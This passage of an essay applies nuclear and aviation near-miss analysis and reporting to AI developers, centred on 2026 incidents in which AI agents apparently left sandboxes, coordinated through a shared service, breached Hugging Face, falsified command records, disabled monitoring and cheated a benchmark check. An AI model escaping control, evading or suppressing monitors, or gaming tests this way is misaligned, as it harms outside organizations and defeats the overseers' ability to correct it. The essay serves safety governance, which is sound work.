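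Navaie goes further and suggests that a pass may be a sign of deception. This cannot be a general rule, because a test is pointless if passing and failing both count against the model. It makes more sense to give a pass less weight when the model could have recognized the test, and to keep taking failures seriously. Drills for staff and written scenarios avoid the problem altogether. So do harmful events that nobody staged, which is one reason to study the agent incidents of 2026 closely.

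### Alarm, complacency and checkable scenarios

A vivid story may lead a company to guard against something that will never happen, while a table of tiny probabilities may reassure it about something that will, as the summary of WASH-1400 could have done. Kroll and colleagues reject arguments from hypothetical future AI, and they warn that multiplying the small failure probabilities of separate components gives a false sense of control. Their objections are good reasons to start with known faults, but they don't justify ignoring accidents that have not happened. WASH-1400 had no meltdown of this type of reactor to study, yet it identified two of the main contributors to the one that followed.

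Developers can keep the failures they imagine realistic by describing them in enough detail to check. In one scenario, an agent might escape its sandbox, evade monitoring and copy itself to outside computers. If this scenario is realistic, developers should occasionally see the early steps without the later ones. It deserves less worry, at least for the model tested, if thousands of suitable runs produce no attempt at even the first step, and much more if agents keep completing the first two.

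The check works only for paths that somebody has written down and that pass through visible steps. Nuclear engineers have not solved this problem either. A fire produced the highest score in the table above, yet NRC guidance from 2024 says most of its plant models still leave out internal fires, internal floods or both. Analysts must assess those hazards separately, often by judgment.

### What an AI precursor analysis would need

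An AI version would have to begin with an end state as definite as core damage. "A copy of the model is running on computers that its developer cannot shut down" might do, whereas "loss of control" is too vague to calculate with. Analysts would then need to map the paths to that state, list the barriers along each path and estimate how often each barrier fails. They would also need a steady supply of honest reports and some independence from the people who decide on releases. The NRC's commissioners saw the same need in 1998, when they insisted that the agency's analysis of operating events stay independent of licensing.

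This example uses invented numbers to show how the scoring might work. An agent trying to escape faces three barriers: the sandbox, an automated monitor and a human response team. If each fails one time in ten, independently, the chance that all three fail is 1 in 1,000. Now suppose an agent gets out of the sandbox and the monitor catches it. The score is the chance that the other two barriers would fail as well, which is 1 in 100. But an agent skilled enough to beat the sandbox may also be good at evading the monitor. If the monitor misses half of such agents, the score rises to 1 in 20, five times what an analyst who assumed independence would have calculated.

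Nobody has good values for these numbers. *The fair reward problem* (2019) notes that nuclear power can score its near misses because it has mature, detailed risk models of individual plants, which most other sectors lack. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) says that experts dispute both the structure of catastrophic AI risk scenarios and the values to put into them. Analysts would also have to revise their estimates for every new AI model, perhaps before they had finished the last set.

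No frontier developer appears to have published a precursor analysis of this kind. One of the closest examples in AI is *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026), which analysed accidents involving humanoid robots. It found that about 73% of them involved two or more overlapping warning signs within 1.5 seconds, and estimated that an accident becomes about 80% likely when three occur together. A robot losing its balance is much easier to define and observe than the failures frontier developers worry about.

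Developers could start with a cruder method that needs no probabilities. For each incident, they could publish the path it belonged to, which barriers failed and which remained. Outsiders could dispute the choice of path, and the count would treat strong and weak barriers alike. But the statistics would then show the difference between an agent that reached the last barrier and one that was stopped by the first.

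## The AI agent incidents of 2026 as organizational failures

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and, without being told to, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident is unusually well documented, though much of the evidence comes from OpenAI, the company responsible. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August and a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Also on 26 August, METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published a joint report on the agents' behavior.

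### What OpenAI was testing

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The intrusion involved GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells, and a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never meant to release. The research model did most of the damage. As is usual in such tests, OpenAI ran both models without the filters it applies to its public products.

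OpenAI assumed the sandbox would isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, and says it had tested and validated it. But the agents installed software through an internal service that many of them shared, and they found they could leave messages for one another there.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Agents that rarely give up are poorly suited to impossible tasks, and OpenAI had not given its agents a good way to stop.

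### Warnings from May to July

On 8 May, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that it could not finish without the internet. It tried and failed to get online. Four days later, another agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet. Around that time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access.

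On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the shared service as a message board and a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

The agents kept going until they overloaded the service, which went down late on 4 July. The next day, responders discovered that somebody or something had taken administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses they knew about and rebuilt it. They also warned the vendor. Responders had identified the message board eight days earlier, but OpenAI says that the board and its significance "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for the response. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and the agents were on the internet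 again just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

### The intrusion and its discovery

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI did not notice. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, without knowing whose agent it was. It had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data.

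OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, this time because agents were attacking the company's own infrastructure. Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the monitoring tool. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them in response to the attack. OpenAI told the public about the incident on 21 July.

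Containment took between one and ten days from the alert on 19 July, depending on what counts as containment. On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running at all. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work that used the research model's family, but they found and shut down one more version on 29 July. The agents had returned to the internet eleven and a half days before the alert.

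The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, says that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it. OpenAI's report instead says that the company found out through the alert of 19 July and the search that followed. In both accounts, the victim detected the attack before OpenAI did.

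### What the outside investigators examined

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices. They had the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning. Roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined it.

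The agents' written reasoning suggests that they spent most of this effort on cheating. Early on, they found a way to produce the correct answer to any task without doing the task. They then spent days trying to fool a check on how they had got the answer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the check. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check.

Wijk and colleagues did not investigate OpenAI as an organization. Their agreement with the company excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes, and the earlier events in training were also out of scope. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not verify it. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report, but they say they disclosed any redaction that was important to their conclusions. CrowdStrike, a security company, validated key findings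 in OpenAI's account, but OpenAI had hired it. The public therefore has independent evidence of what the agents did but must rely mostly on OpenAI's account of how its staff acted.

The two reports are also hard to reconcile on whether agents succeeded in falsifying records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which agents had run one command but made it look as though they had run another. All the cases they saw were small tests. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both could be true if those logs differ from the transcripts the investigators received. But if agents can alter part of the record, even briefly, investigators need a second record to check it against.

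### The other incidents

The lawsuit also alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports. If so, agents had reached a government's data several weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Late discovery is a separate organizational problem, because a company cannot warn the people affected until it knows what its agents have done.

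The 20 September incident is more revealing because it happened after OpenAI had tightened its security. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint alleges that an agent left its sandbox during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two more hours until human reviewers intervened. OpenAI's detection had apparently become much faster, but its response had not caught up.

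Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three outside organizations during misconfigured evaluations, some of which dated back to April. A misconfiguration is a more ordinary failure than the one at OpenAI, where agents found weaknesses that nobody knew about. A developer can catch a misconfiguration before a test begins by checking that the barrier is in place, much as a nuclear operator tests a backup pump before relying on it.

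Incidents at Meta and Google involved the same contractor, Irregular. If a fault in Irregular's work caused both, they are better evidence about Irregular than about the two developers' cultures, and a fix at either developer would leave the other exposed. They would also count as one failure in any estimate of how often barriers fail. But sharing a contractor does not prove a common cause. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI described incidents involving Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute as separate from the Hugging Face attack.

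### Sorting the causes

The table below sorts the causes under headings drawn from HRO research. "Established" means the outside investigators confirmed the point, "admitted" means OpenAI reported it about itself, and "alleged" means it rests on California's complaint, which no court has ruled on.

| Heading | What went wrong | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier signals not acted on | A team saw forbidden internet access in late May, and nobody prevented it from recurring | Admitted by OpenAI |
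| Earlier signals not acted on | On-call staff let the ExploitGym run continue after the alert of 27 June | Admitted by OpenAI |
| Untested assumptions about barriers | Agents that OpenAI meant to isolate could communicate through a shared service | Established by Wijk and colleagues |
| Untested assumptions about barriers | OpenAI resumed evaluations after blocking the known weaknesses, and agents quickly found others | Admitted by OpenAI |
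| Weak knowledge of live operations | The monitors that read agents' reasoning did not run on these evaluations | Admitted by OpenAI |
| Slow escalation | Leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board | Admitted by OpenAI |
| Slow escalation | The September training run continued for two hours after detection | Alleged by the California Attorney General |
| Culture | OpenAI put growth and rapid development ahead of safety | Alleged by the California Attorney General |

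Missed warnings look more obvious afterwards. OpenAI's responders presumably deal with many alerts that come to nothing, as the NRC's reviewers do. Without knowing how many similar alerts OpenAI correctly dismissed, outsiders cannot say whether its staff were unusually careless. This defence works fairly well for the failed attempt of 8 May, which was one event in an enormous training run.

The responders on 27 June understood that agents were communicating with one another and trying to reach other systems, and still saw no need to stop. A deckhand on an aircraft carrier would have had to stop operations first and analyze the problem later. OpenAI's staff seem to have treated continuing the run as the default, when the agents' behavior should have made them require a reason to continue.

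OpenAI did test its sandbox, so the heading about untested assumptions needs some qualification. But it apparently did not test whether the sandbox would hold against many persistent agents that shared their discoveries. After the July outage, OpenAI had clear evidence that agents could take over a service inside the research environment. Blocking the known weaknesses was a reasonable repair, but it gave little assurance against agents assigned to find unknown ones.

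The most troubling organizational failure may be the loss of information between late May and early July, which better sandboxes would not fix. One team knew about the internet access, and responders later knew about the message board, but the leaders who decided what to do on 5 July did not have all the relevant information.

OpenAI accepted slightly less blame in its technical report than in the summary it published the same day. The report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the summary says that they should have. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) gave the harsher account, that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on them.

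California's claim about culture is much harder to assess. OpenAI's quick return to testing after the outage could mean that the company cared too much about speed or that it misunderstood the danger. An investigator would need internal messages, deadlines and interviews to determine which, and the joint report did not cover them. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit singles it out over "a challenge that’s been identified by every major AI lab". The incidents at other developers give this some support, but they do not explain why OpenAI's own staff let the June run continue.

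### Near misses or accidents?

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that it was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get". On this view, the incident is close to a near miss, because it exposed a very dangerous weakness while doing little harm.

The harm was limited. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets. According to IBTimes UK, the agents accessed no customer content except five datasets whose names and files suggested a link to the cyber benchmarks.

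The incident was a warning that came with little harm to OpenAI but more to others. Agents gained the ability to change Hugging Face's private source code, and the company had to rebuild servers and replace credentials. Neither Hugging Face nor the strangers whose exposed passwords or tokens the agents used had agreed to take part in OpenAI's test.

Because the agents harmed outsiders, the attack on Hugging Face was an accident, though a fairly small one. It may also have been a precursor of something much worse, such as agents that take over computers and cannot be shut down. Similarly, a fire at a nuclear plant can both injure a worker and bring the reactor closer to a meltdown.

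The label matters because people tend to take a near miss as reassuring evidence that some barrier held. Here the sandbox failed, the monitors of agents' reasoning were not running, and OpenAI's response team arrived after the attack was over. Wijk and colleagues say that Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and that many agents' runs had already ended on the 12th for reasons the investigators could not determine. The harm also stayed small partly because the agents were trying to cheat on a test and had little use for most of what they could reach. OpenAI could not rely on any of these circumstances to limit the harm in another incident.

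The events of 27 June and 5 July fit the near-miss label better. Most of the known damage at that stage was to OpenAI's own systems, and the company could have learned from it before agents broke into anyone else's. Although agents had already used exposed credentials belonging to Hugging Face users in May, 5 July was probably the last warning OpenAI could have had with little harm to outsiders.

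### What the companies say they changed

Besides pausing some of its training, OpenAI says it has changed how it isolates agents, monitors them and responds to alerts. It now requires agents doing high-risk work to run in stronger sandboxes with two separate layers of network controls, and prohibits them from accessing the internet directly or indirectly, except through a controlled service for particular tasks. Automated monitors must read the written reasoning of all tool-using models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, during both reinforcement learning and evaluations.

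The new rule for responders is the change closest to HRO practice. The most severe alerts page somebody at any hour, and if responders cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule should stop a run like the one on 27 June, which was allowed to continue because the danger was uncertain. OpenAI also says it is clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve its restart.

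According to OpenAI, its current monitors would have caught the relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to improve how its monitors recognize this kind of behavior, so the result is weaker evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar kind. An earlier page would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and nobody did so adequately in June.

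Some of the changes were unfinished in August. OpenAI's list of "Changes made" includes tools that it "is developing", such as one to find and halt evaluations across the company. The alleged two-hour delay in September suggests why this tool matters. If the alert involved was among the most severe, the delay was four times as long as the new rule allows.

The monitors may also be vulnerable. According to the attorney general's account in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that it had also discovered that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI deserves credit for reporting this, but a monitor that an agent can turn off should not count as an independent barrier against that agent.

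In a post of 31 August 2026, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Stopping was a sensible first step after its misconfigured tests had reached real organizations, because it gave staff time to check the barriers while no agent was running against them.

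## Reporting near misses and protecting those who report them

During the July outage at OpenAI, some staff knew that agents had built a message board, but the leaders handling the outage did not. A good reporting system gets such knowledge to people who can act on it, including people at other companies. In 1974, a United Airlines crew descended too early towards Dulles airport near Washington and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the US airline industry had no established way to warn pilots at other airlines. Six weeks later, in December, a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

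### How aviation collects near misses

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots had an obvious reason not to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over them, took over the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) works like this:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends NASA an account of something unsafe, which may be the reporter's own mistake.
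2. Analysts with long experience in aviation read the report and may phone the reporter with questions.
3. If they find a hazard that needs quick attention, NASA sends an alert to the FAA or whoever else can fix it, without saying who reported it. NASA cannot order anyone to act.
4. NASA returns the part of the form that carries the reporter's name, stamped with the date as proof of filing. Analysts then delete the names of people and companies from the report, and remove or blur dates and other details that could identify the reporter.
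5. The stripped report goes into a public database, and NASA reprints instructive ones in a monthly newsletter.

In return for reports, the FAA waives the penalty for many honest mistakes. A pilot who strays into restricted airspace by accident and reports it within ten days may still get a violation on his record, but he pays no fine and keeps his licence. The FAA cannot use the report as evidence against him, although it can use evidence from elsewhere, such as radar.

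The waiver excludes deliberate violations, crimes, accidents and conduct that shows a pilot is unfit to fly. It also excludes anyone the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years. Reports of crimes and accidents are not confidential either, and NASA passes them to the authorities with the reporter's name attached.

ASRS is confidential rather than anonymous so that analysts can ask the reporter questions before removing the name. NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity in well over a million reports.

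### Mandatory reports in nuclear power

US nuclear operators must phone the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) within one hour of declaring an emergency, and within four or eight hours of various lesser events, such as an unplanned reactor shutdown. For many events, they must also submit a written report within 60 days, giving the cause, the safety consequences and the planned repairs. The NRC publishes these reports with the plant's name. It can penalize operators both for a fault and for failing to report it, but it is more lenient when they find and fix their own violations.

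Every nuclear plant must report a defined set of events, so the NRC gets a fairly complete record and can score how close each event came to core damage. But mandatory reporting misses events that aren't on the list, such as the wrong engine settings that Navy crews corrected before a landing.

AI developers need both mandatory and voluntary reporting. A regulator can reasonably require developers to report every agent that breaks into an outside system, and can check those reports against logs. But it is unlikely to be able to force an engineer to admit that she misread an alert when nothing came of it, so reports of that kind depend on her willingness to come forward.

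### Just culture

In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), the psychologist James Reason argued that for people to report, an organization needs a *just culture*, in which staff can report honest errors without punishment but everyone knows that recklessness will still be punished. He rejected blanket amnesty because colleagues lose faith in a system that lets dangerous people go unpunished.

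Reason used a series of questions to decide whether an unsafe act deserves blame. Did the person intend the harm? Did they knowingly break a safety rule, and if so, was the rule available, understandable and workable? Would another person with the same training have done the same thing in the same position? If so, blaming the individual is pointless, because the next person in the job will probably make the same mistake. Reason believed that the great majority of unsafe acts were blameless by this standard.

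He also listed what makes people willing to report: protection from discipline as far as practicable, confidentiality, an easy form, quick feedback, and a separation between the people who collect reports and the people who can punish. ASRS has all of these. An AI company that runs its own reporting channel can easily provide the form and the feedback, but the separation is difficult because the company is also the employer.

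Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and airline pilot, objects in *Just Culture* (2007) that the facts alone do not determine the line between error and recklessness. Someone has to draw it, and he thinks who draws it matters more than where it goes.

### What should count as a near miss?

Existing definitions differ on whether an event must cause harm to count. An entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), does not classify the event as an incident because no harm had followed. OpenAI's disclosure framework of September 2026 is broader. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, it covers unauthorized actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, whether or not they cause harm. The framework covers model misbehavior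 well, but a near miss can also begin with a person or a broken safeguard.

A workable definition of a near miss at an AI developer might be an unplanned event in which a model, a staff member or a safeguard did not do what it should have, and which could well have led to serious harm if one more safeguard had failed or one lucky circumstance had been different. Serious harm has to include a break-in at another organization and a model that its developer cannot shut down. If it meant only mass casualties, hardly any event would qualify until it was nearly too late to prevent them.

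The table applies this definition to four cases.

| Event | A near miss if | Not a near miss if |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked escape attempt | An agent tries to leave its sandbox during ordinary work, and the last effective barrier stops it | Testers set the agent a task to see whether it would try, or several sound barriers remained |
| Reward signal applied by mistake | A bug rewards a capable model for hiding its reasoning, and staff notice just before they start relying on that reasoning to monitor it | The bug affects a small experimental model that nobody will use |
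| Skipped evaluation | Staff release a model without a required test for dangerous skills, and a later test happens to find none | Someone with the authority to do so dropped the test beforehand and recorded why |
| Missed alert | Nobody reads an alert about a real intrusion attempt, which fails for some other reason | The alert was false |

The skipped evaluation is the hardest case. It counts as a near miss even if the later test finds nothing, because the staff who released the model did not know that and relied on luck, which the definition is meant to cover. A manager could still fairly say that nobody came close to harm, since the model was never dangerous in that respect. A deliberate decision to drop the test can be just as dangerous, but it should be classed as a waiver and needs a different kind of review.

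To apply "one more safeguard", somebody must also know how many safeguards were left, and after the events of 2026 developers should not be confident that they do. A safeguard that nobody has tested against the model in question should probably not count. The person reporting should not have to work any of this out. ASRS lets people report whatever worried them and leaves the sorting to analysts, and a developer should do the same. The false alert that nobody read, for instance, is worth reporting because the next unread alert may be real.

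### What developers report now

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. Automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press can reveal a possible incident. Staff then judge its severity, investigate the root cause and decide whether the law requires a report. Afterward, OpenAI "may" hold a retrospective "if needed" to record the lessons. An HRO would require this step, because the lessons are the main reason to investigate an event that did no harm.

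The September framework added a way for any employee to flag a suspected incident. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, OpenAI will publish ready cases within six business days and cases needing a minor investigation within twelve. Larger investigations, especially those involving other organizations, can take longer. The company's senior safety and alignment leaders decide which cases need more investigation, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

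These deadlines are fast for ordinary cases, and most other developers have promised nothing so specific. But the exception covers the cases that matter most to outsiders. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* reports that OpenAI identified the June breach of an Australian government website in August but told the government only on 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, admitted that the company should have been much quicker. He said it alerts an affected organization once it is confident that something happened, but he did not commit to a deadline. Nuclear operators have to phone before they analyse what happened, and that is surely the better order for intrusions into other people's systems.

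The framework also lets OpenAI choose what it publishes. OpenAI released six reports with the framework, and CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* notes that the company called them an initial set rather than a full account. OpenAI had earlier chosen not to disclose that agents took over a dormant German wiki, on the grounds that this was not a security incident and resembled behavior it had already reported. A nuclear regulator would want repeated faults reported too, because a repeat suggests the first repair did not work.

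OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, includes incident response and disclosure, along with sandboxing, alignment tests and monitoring, in how the company manages a model from training to release. They belong there, but whether staff use the reporting channel will depend more on what happens to the first people who do than on its place in this process.

Developers also share some information privately. In 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A trick that agents use to escape sandboxes fits these categories well, but it is less obvious where a skipped evaluation or a misread alert would fit, although another developer might learn just as much from it.

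### What the law requires

Three sets of rules matter most to the leading developers. California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and is aimed at companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's code of practice explains how developers can meet their duties under the EU AI Act, which presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk.

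| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police if the danger is imminent |
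| RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | A similar list of safety incidents | 72 hours | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents involving the model | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

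Most of these triggers require harm. The main exception is SB 53's provision on deception, which could cover an escape attempt in which the agent tampered with its own monitoring. None of the other three near misses in the earlier table would normally trigger a report. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, likewise notes that OpenAI has signed the EU code, but that the code's deadlines do not cover events like the German wiki incident.

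SB 53 borrows from aviation by exempting incident reports from California's public records law and, from 2027, requiring the Office of Emergency Services to publish an anonymized summary each year. But the office can share reports with other government bodies, and the law does not waive penalties for developers who report promptly.

### Eighty incidents, or tens of thousands?

Press reports in autumn 2026 gave very different incident totals. California's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents at OpenAI that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents.

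The totals measure different things. A prosecutor selected the 80 events, all at one company, to support a lawsuit. The tens of thousands come from unnamed sources, span at least two companies and include any step that an outside evaluator would consider problematic, whether or not the attempt succeeded. Most had caused no known harm, and some came from tests in which staff were trying to make the model misbehave. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, for example, tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs of a test that it could not pass any other way. At that rate, a million such runs would produce 15,000 escape attempts, but that total would not measure how often the model would try to escape during ordinary work.

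Other counts differ. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a security company's ledger of 59 publicly reported incidents up to 30 October, and ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* cites a Vienna database with 30 since 2022. KBC's *OpenAI fires workers for mishandling ‘sensitive information’* reports that OpenAI told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity linked to its systems. That figure counts organizations rather than incidents, and OpenAI said that a notice did not mean anyone's system had been compromised.

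The number of incidents a company reports depends partly on how hard it looks. Anthropic found the three incidents it disclosed in July by scanning 141,000 transcripts. It later found a fourth in a set of transcripts that its AI-assisted search had missed, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*.

The number of staff reports is also a poor measure of safety, because it depends on how willing staff are to report. Suppose a developer has 100 near misses in a year and staff report 10% of them, so it receives 10 reports. The next year it has 60 near misses, but staff trust the system more and report half, so it receives 30. Reports have tripled even though the company has become safer. A journalist or board member who sees only the reports will conclude that it has become less safe, and a manager whose bonus depends on a low number can get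 one by frightening staff out of reporting. NASA warns users of ASRS data that the number of reports about a problem does not show how common it is.

A developer can correct for this if it has a second way of finding near misses. Suppose its monitors independently find 20 each year. If staff reported 2 of those 20 in the first year, the reporting rate was about 10%, and the 10 reports imply about 100 near misses. If they reported 10 of the 20 in the second year, the rate was about 50%, and the 30 reports imply about 60. Samples of 20 give only rough estimates, and the estimated totals will be too low if staff and monitors tend to notice the same obvious events. Even so, the reporting rate is much better to publish than the raw count, and a company that wants a just culture should want it to rise.

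### Lawsuits and trade secrets

Company lawyers have good reason to dislike near-miss reports, because they can become evidence in court. An engineer's memo admitting that the sandbox was weak would greatly help anyone suing over the next escape. California sued OpenAI two months after the company promised to disclose more.

Since 2005, US federal law has kept certain safety reports that hospitals send to approved organizations out of most lawsuits, but patients can still use the original medical records. A similar law for AI developers could protect an engineer's report and the analysis of it while leaving the AI agents' logs open to courts. Victims would still have evidence of what happened to them, and companies would have one less reason to stop staff from writing things down. The law should not cover events that harmed outsiders, just as the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) excludes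 accidents.

Developers also worry that rivals will learn how they train models, or that criminals will learn about a weakness before anyone has fixed it. Most lessons can be shared without such detail. A report that "agents used a shared software service to communicate between sandboxes" would help every other developer and reveal little about how the model was trained. When security researchers find a weakness in another company's software, they routinely tell the vendor first and the public later. Companies now withhold far more than the need for secrecy can justify. In the ledger that IT Brew describes, the root cause is fully given for only 24% of incidents.

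Removing names from reports protects people less well in AI than in aviation. There are hundreds of thousands of American pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, so a rival could often guess which developer had the problem. Colleagues could also guess which member of a four-person team had reported it. An outside body could partly solve this by holding reports back and publishing them in batches, though it would still protect reporters less well than NASA does.

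### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three researchers for mishandling sensitive information, including in work involving an outside organization that evaluates AI models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* identifies them as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

Three safety researchers fired by OpenAI published a letter to the company's safety oversight groups. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he got no further details. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI models possible to monitor, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the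 three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that they also feared the company's handling of the dismissals had discouraged others from speaking freely.

OpenAI responded on 9 October in a statement that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes at length. Its research leaders said that an investigation had found a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described, and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. They gave no details of the breach, and promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes.

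Some evidence favours OpenAI. All three had publicly criticized the pace or risks of AI development for weeks, and on 11 September Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so. The company evidently tolerated this public criticism, but that is weak evidence about whether it would tolerate someone sharing internal information with an investigator.

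OpenAI has not published answers to Reason's questions: whether the researchers knew they were breaking a rule, whether the rule was workable for somebody whose job was to talk to METR, and whether a careful colleague in the same job would have shared the same material. It may have good answers, and privacy may be a legitimate reason not to publish them. But OpenAI wrote the rules, investigated the breach and imposed the penalty, and METR's work concerned OpenAI's own failures. Even if the dismissals were entirely fair, staff who cannot tell what the rules allowed will probably share much less than they could. An independent reviewer could have read the confidential evidence and told staff whether the company had applied its rules properly.

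The arrangements for outside assessors that OpenAI announced in November may add to this caution. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, one of the assessors, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it has a process for responding to things they learn informally. But an engineer with something awkward to report wants to know whether her employer will find out who reported it, and Apollo cannot promise her the confidentiality that ASRS can promise a pilot.

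### Whistleblower protection

SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report, which meets Reason's demand for feedback better than many companies do voluntarily.

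The law leaves out many people who might see a near miss, including contractors and employees whose jobs don't involve safety. California's general whistleblower law covers more employees, but mainly when they reasonably believe someone has broken the law, and misreading an alert usually doesn't break any law. In the EU, the whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 and includes contractors, but it also mainly protects people who report lawbreaking.

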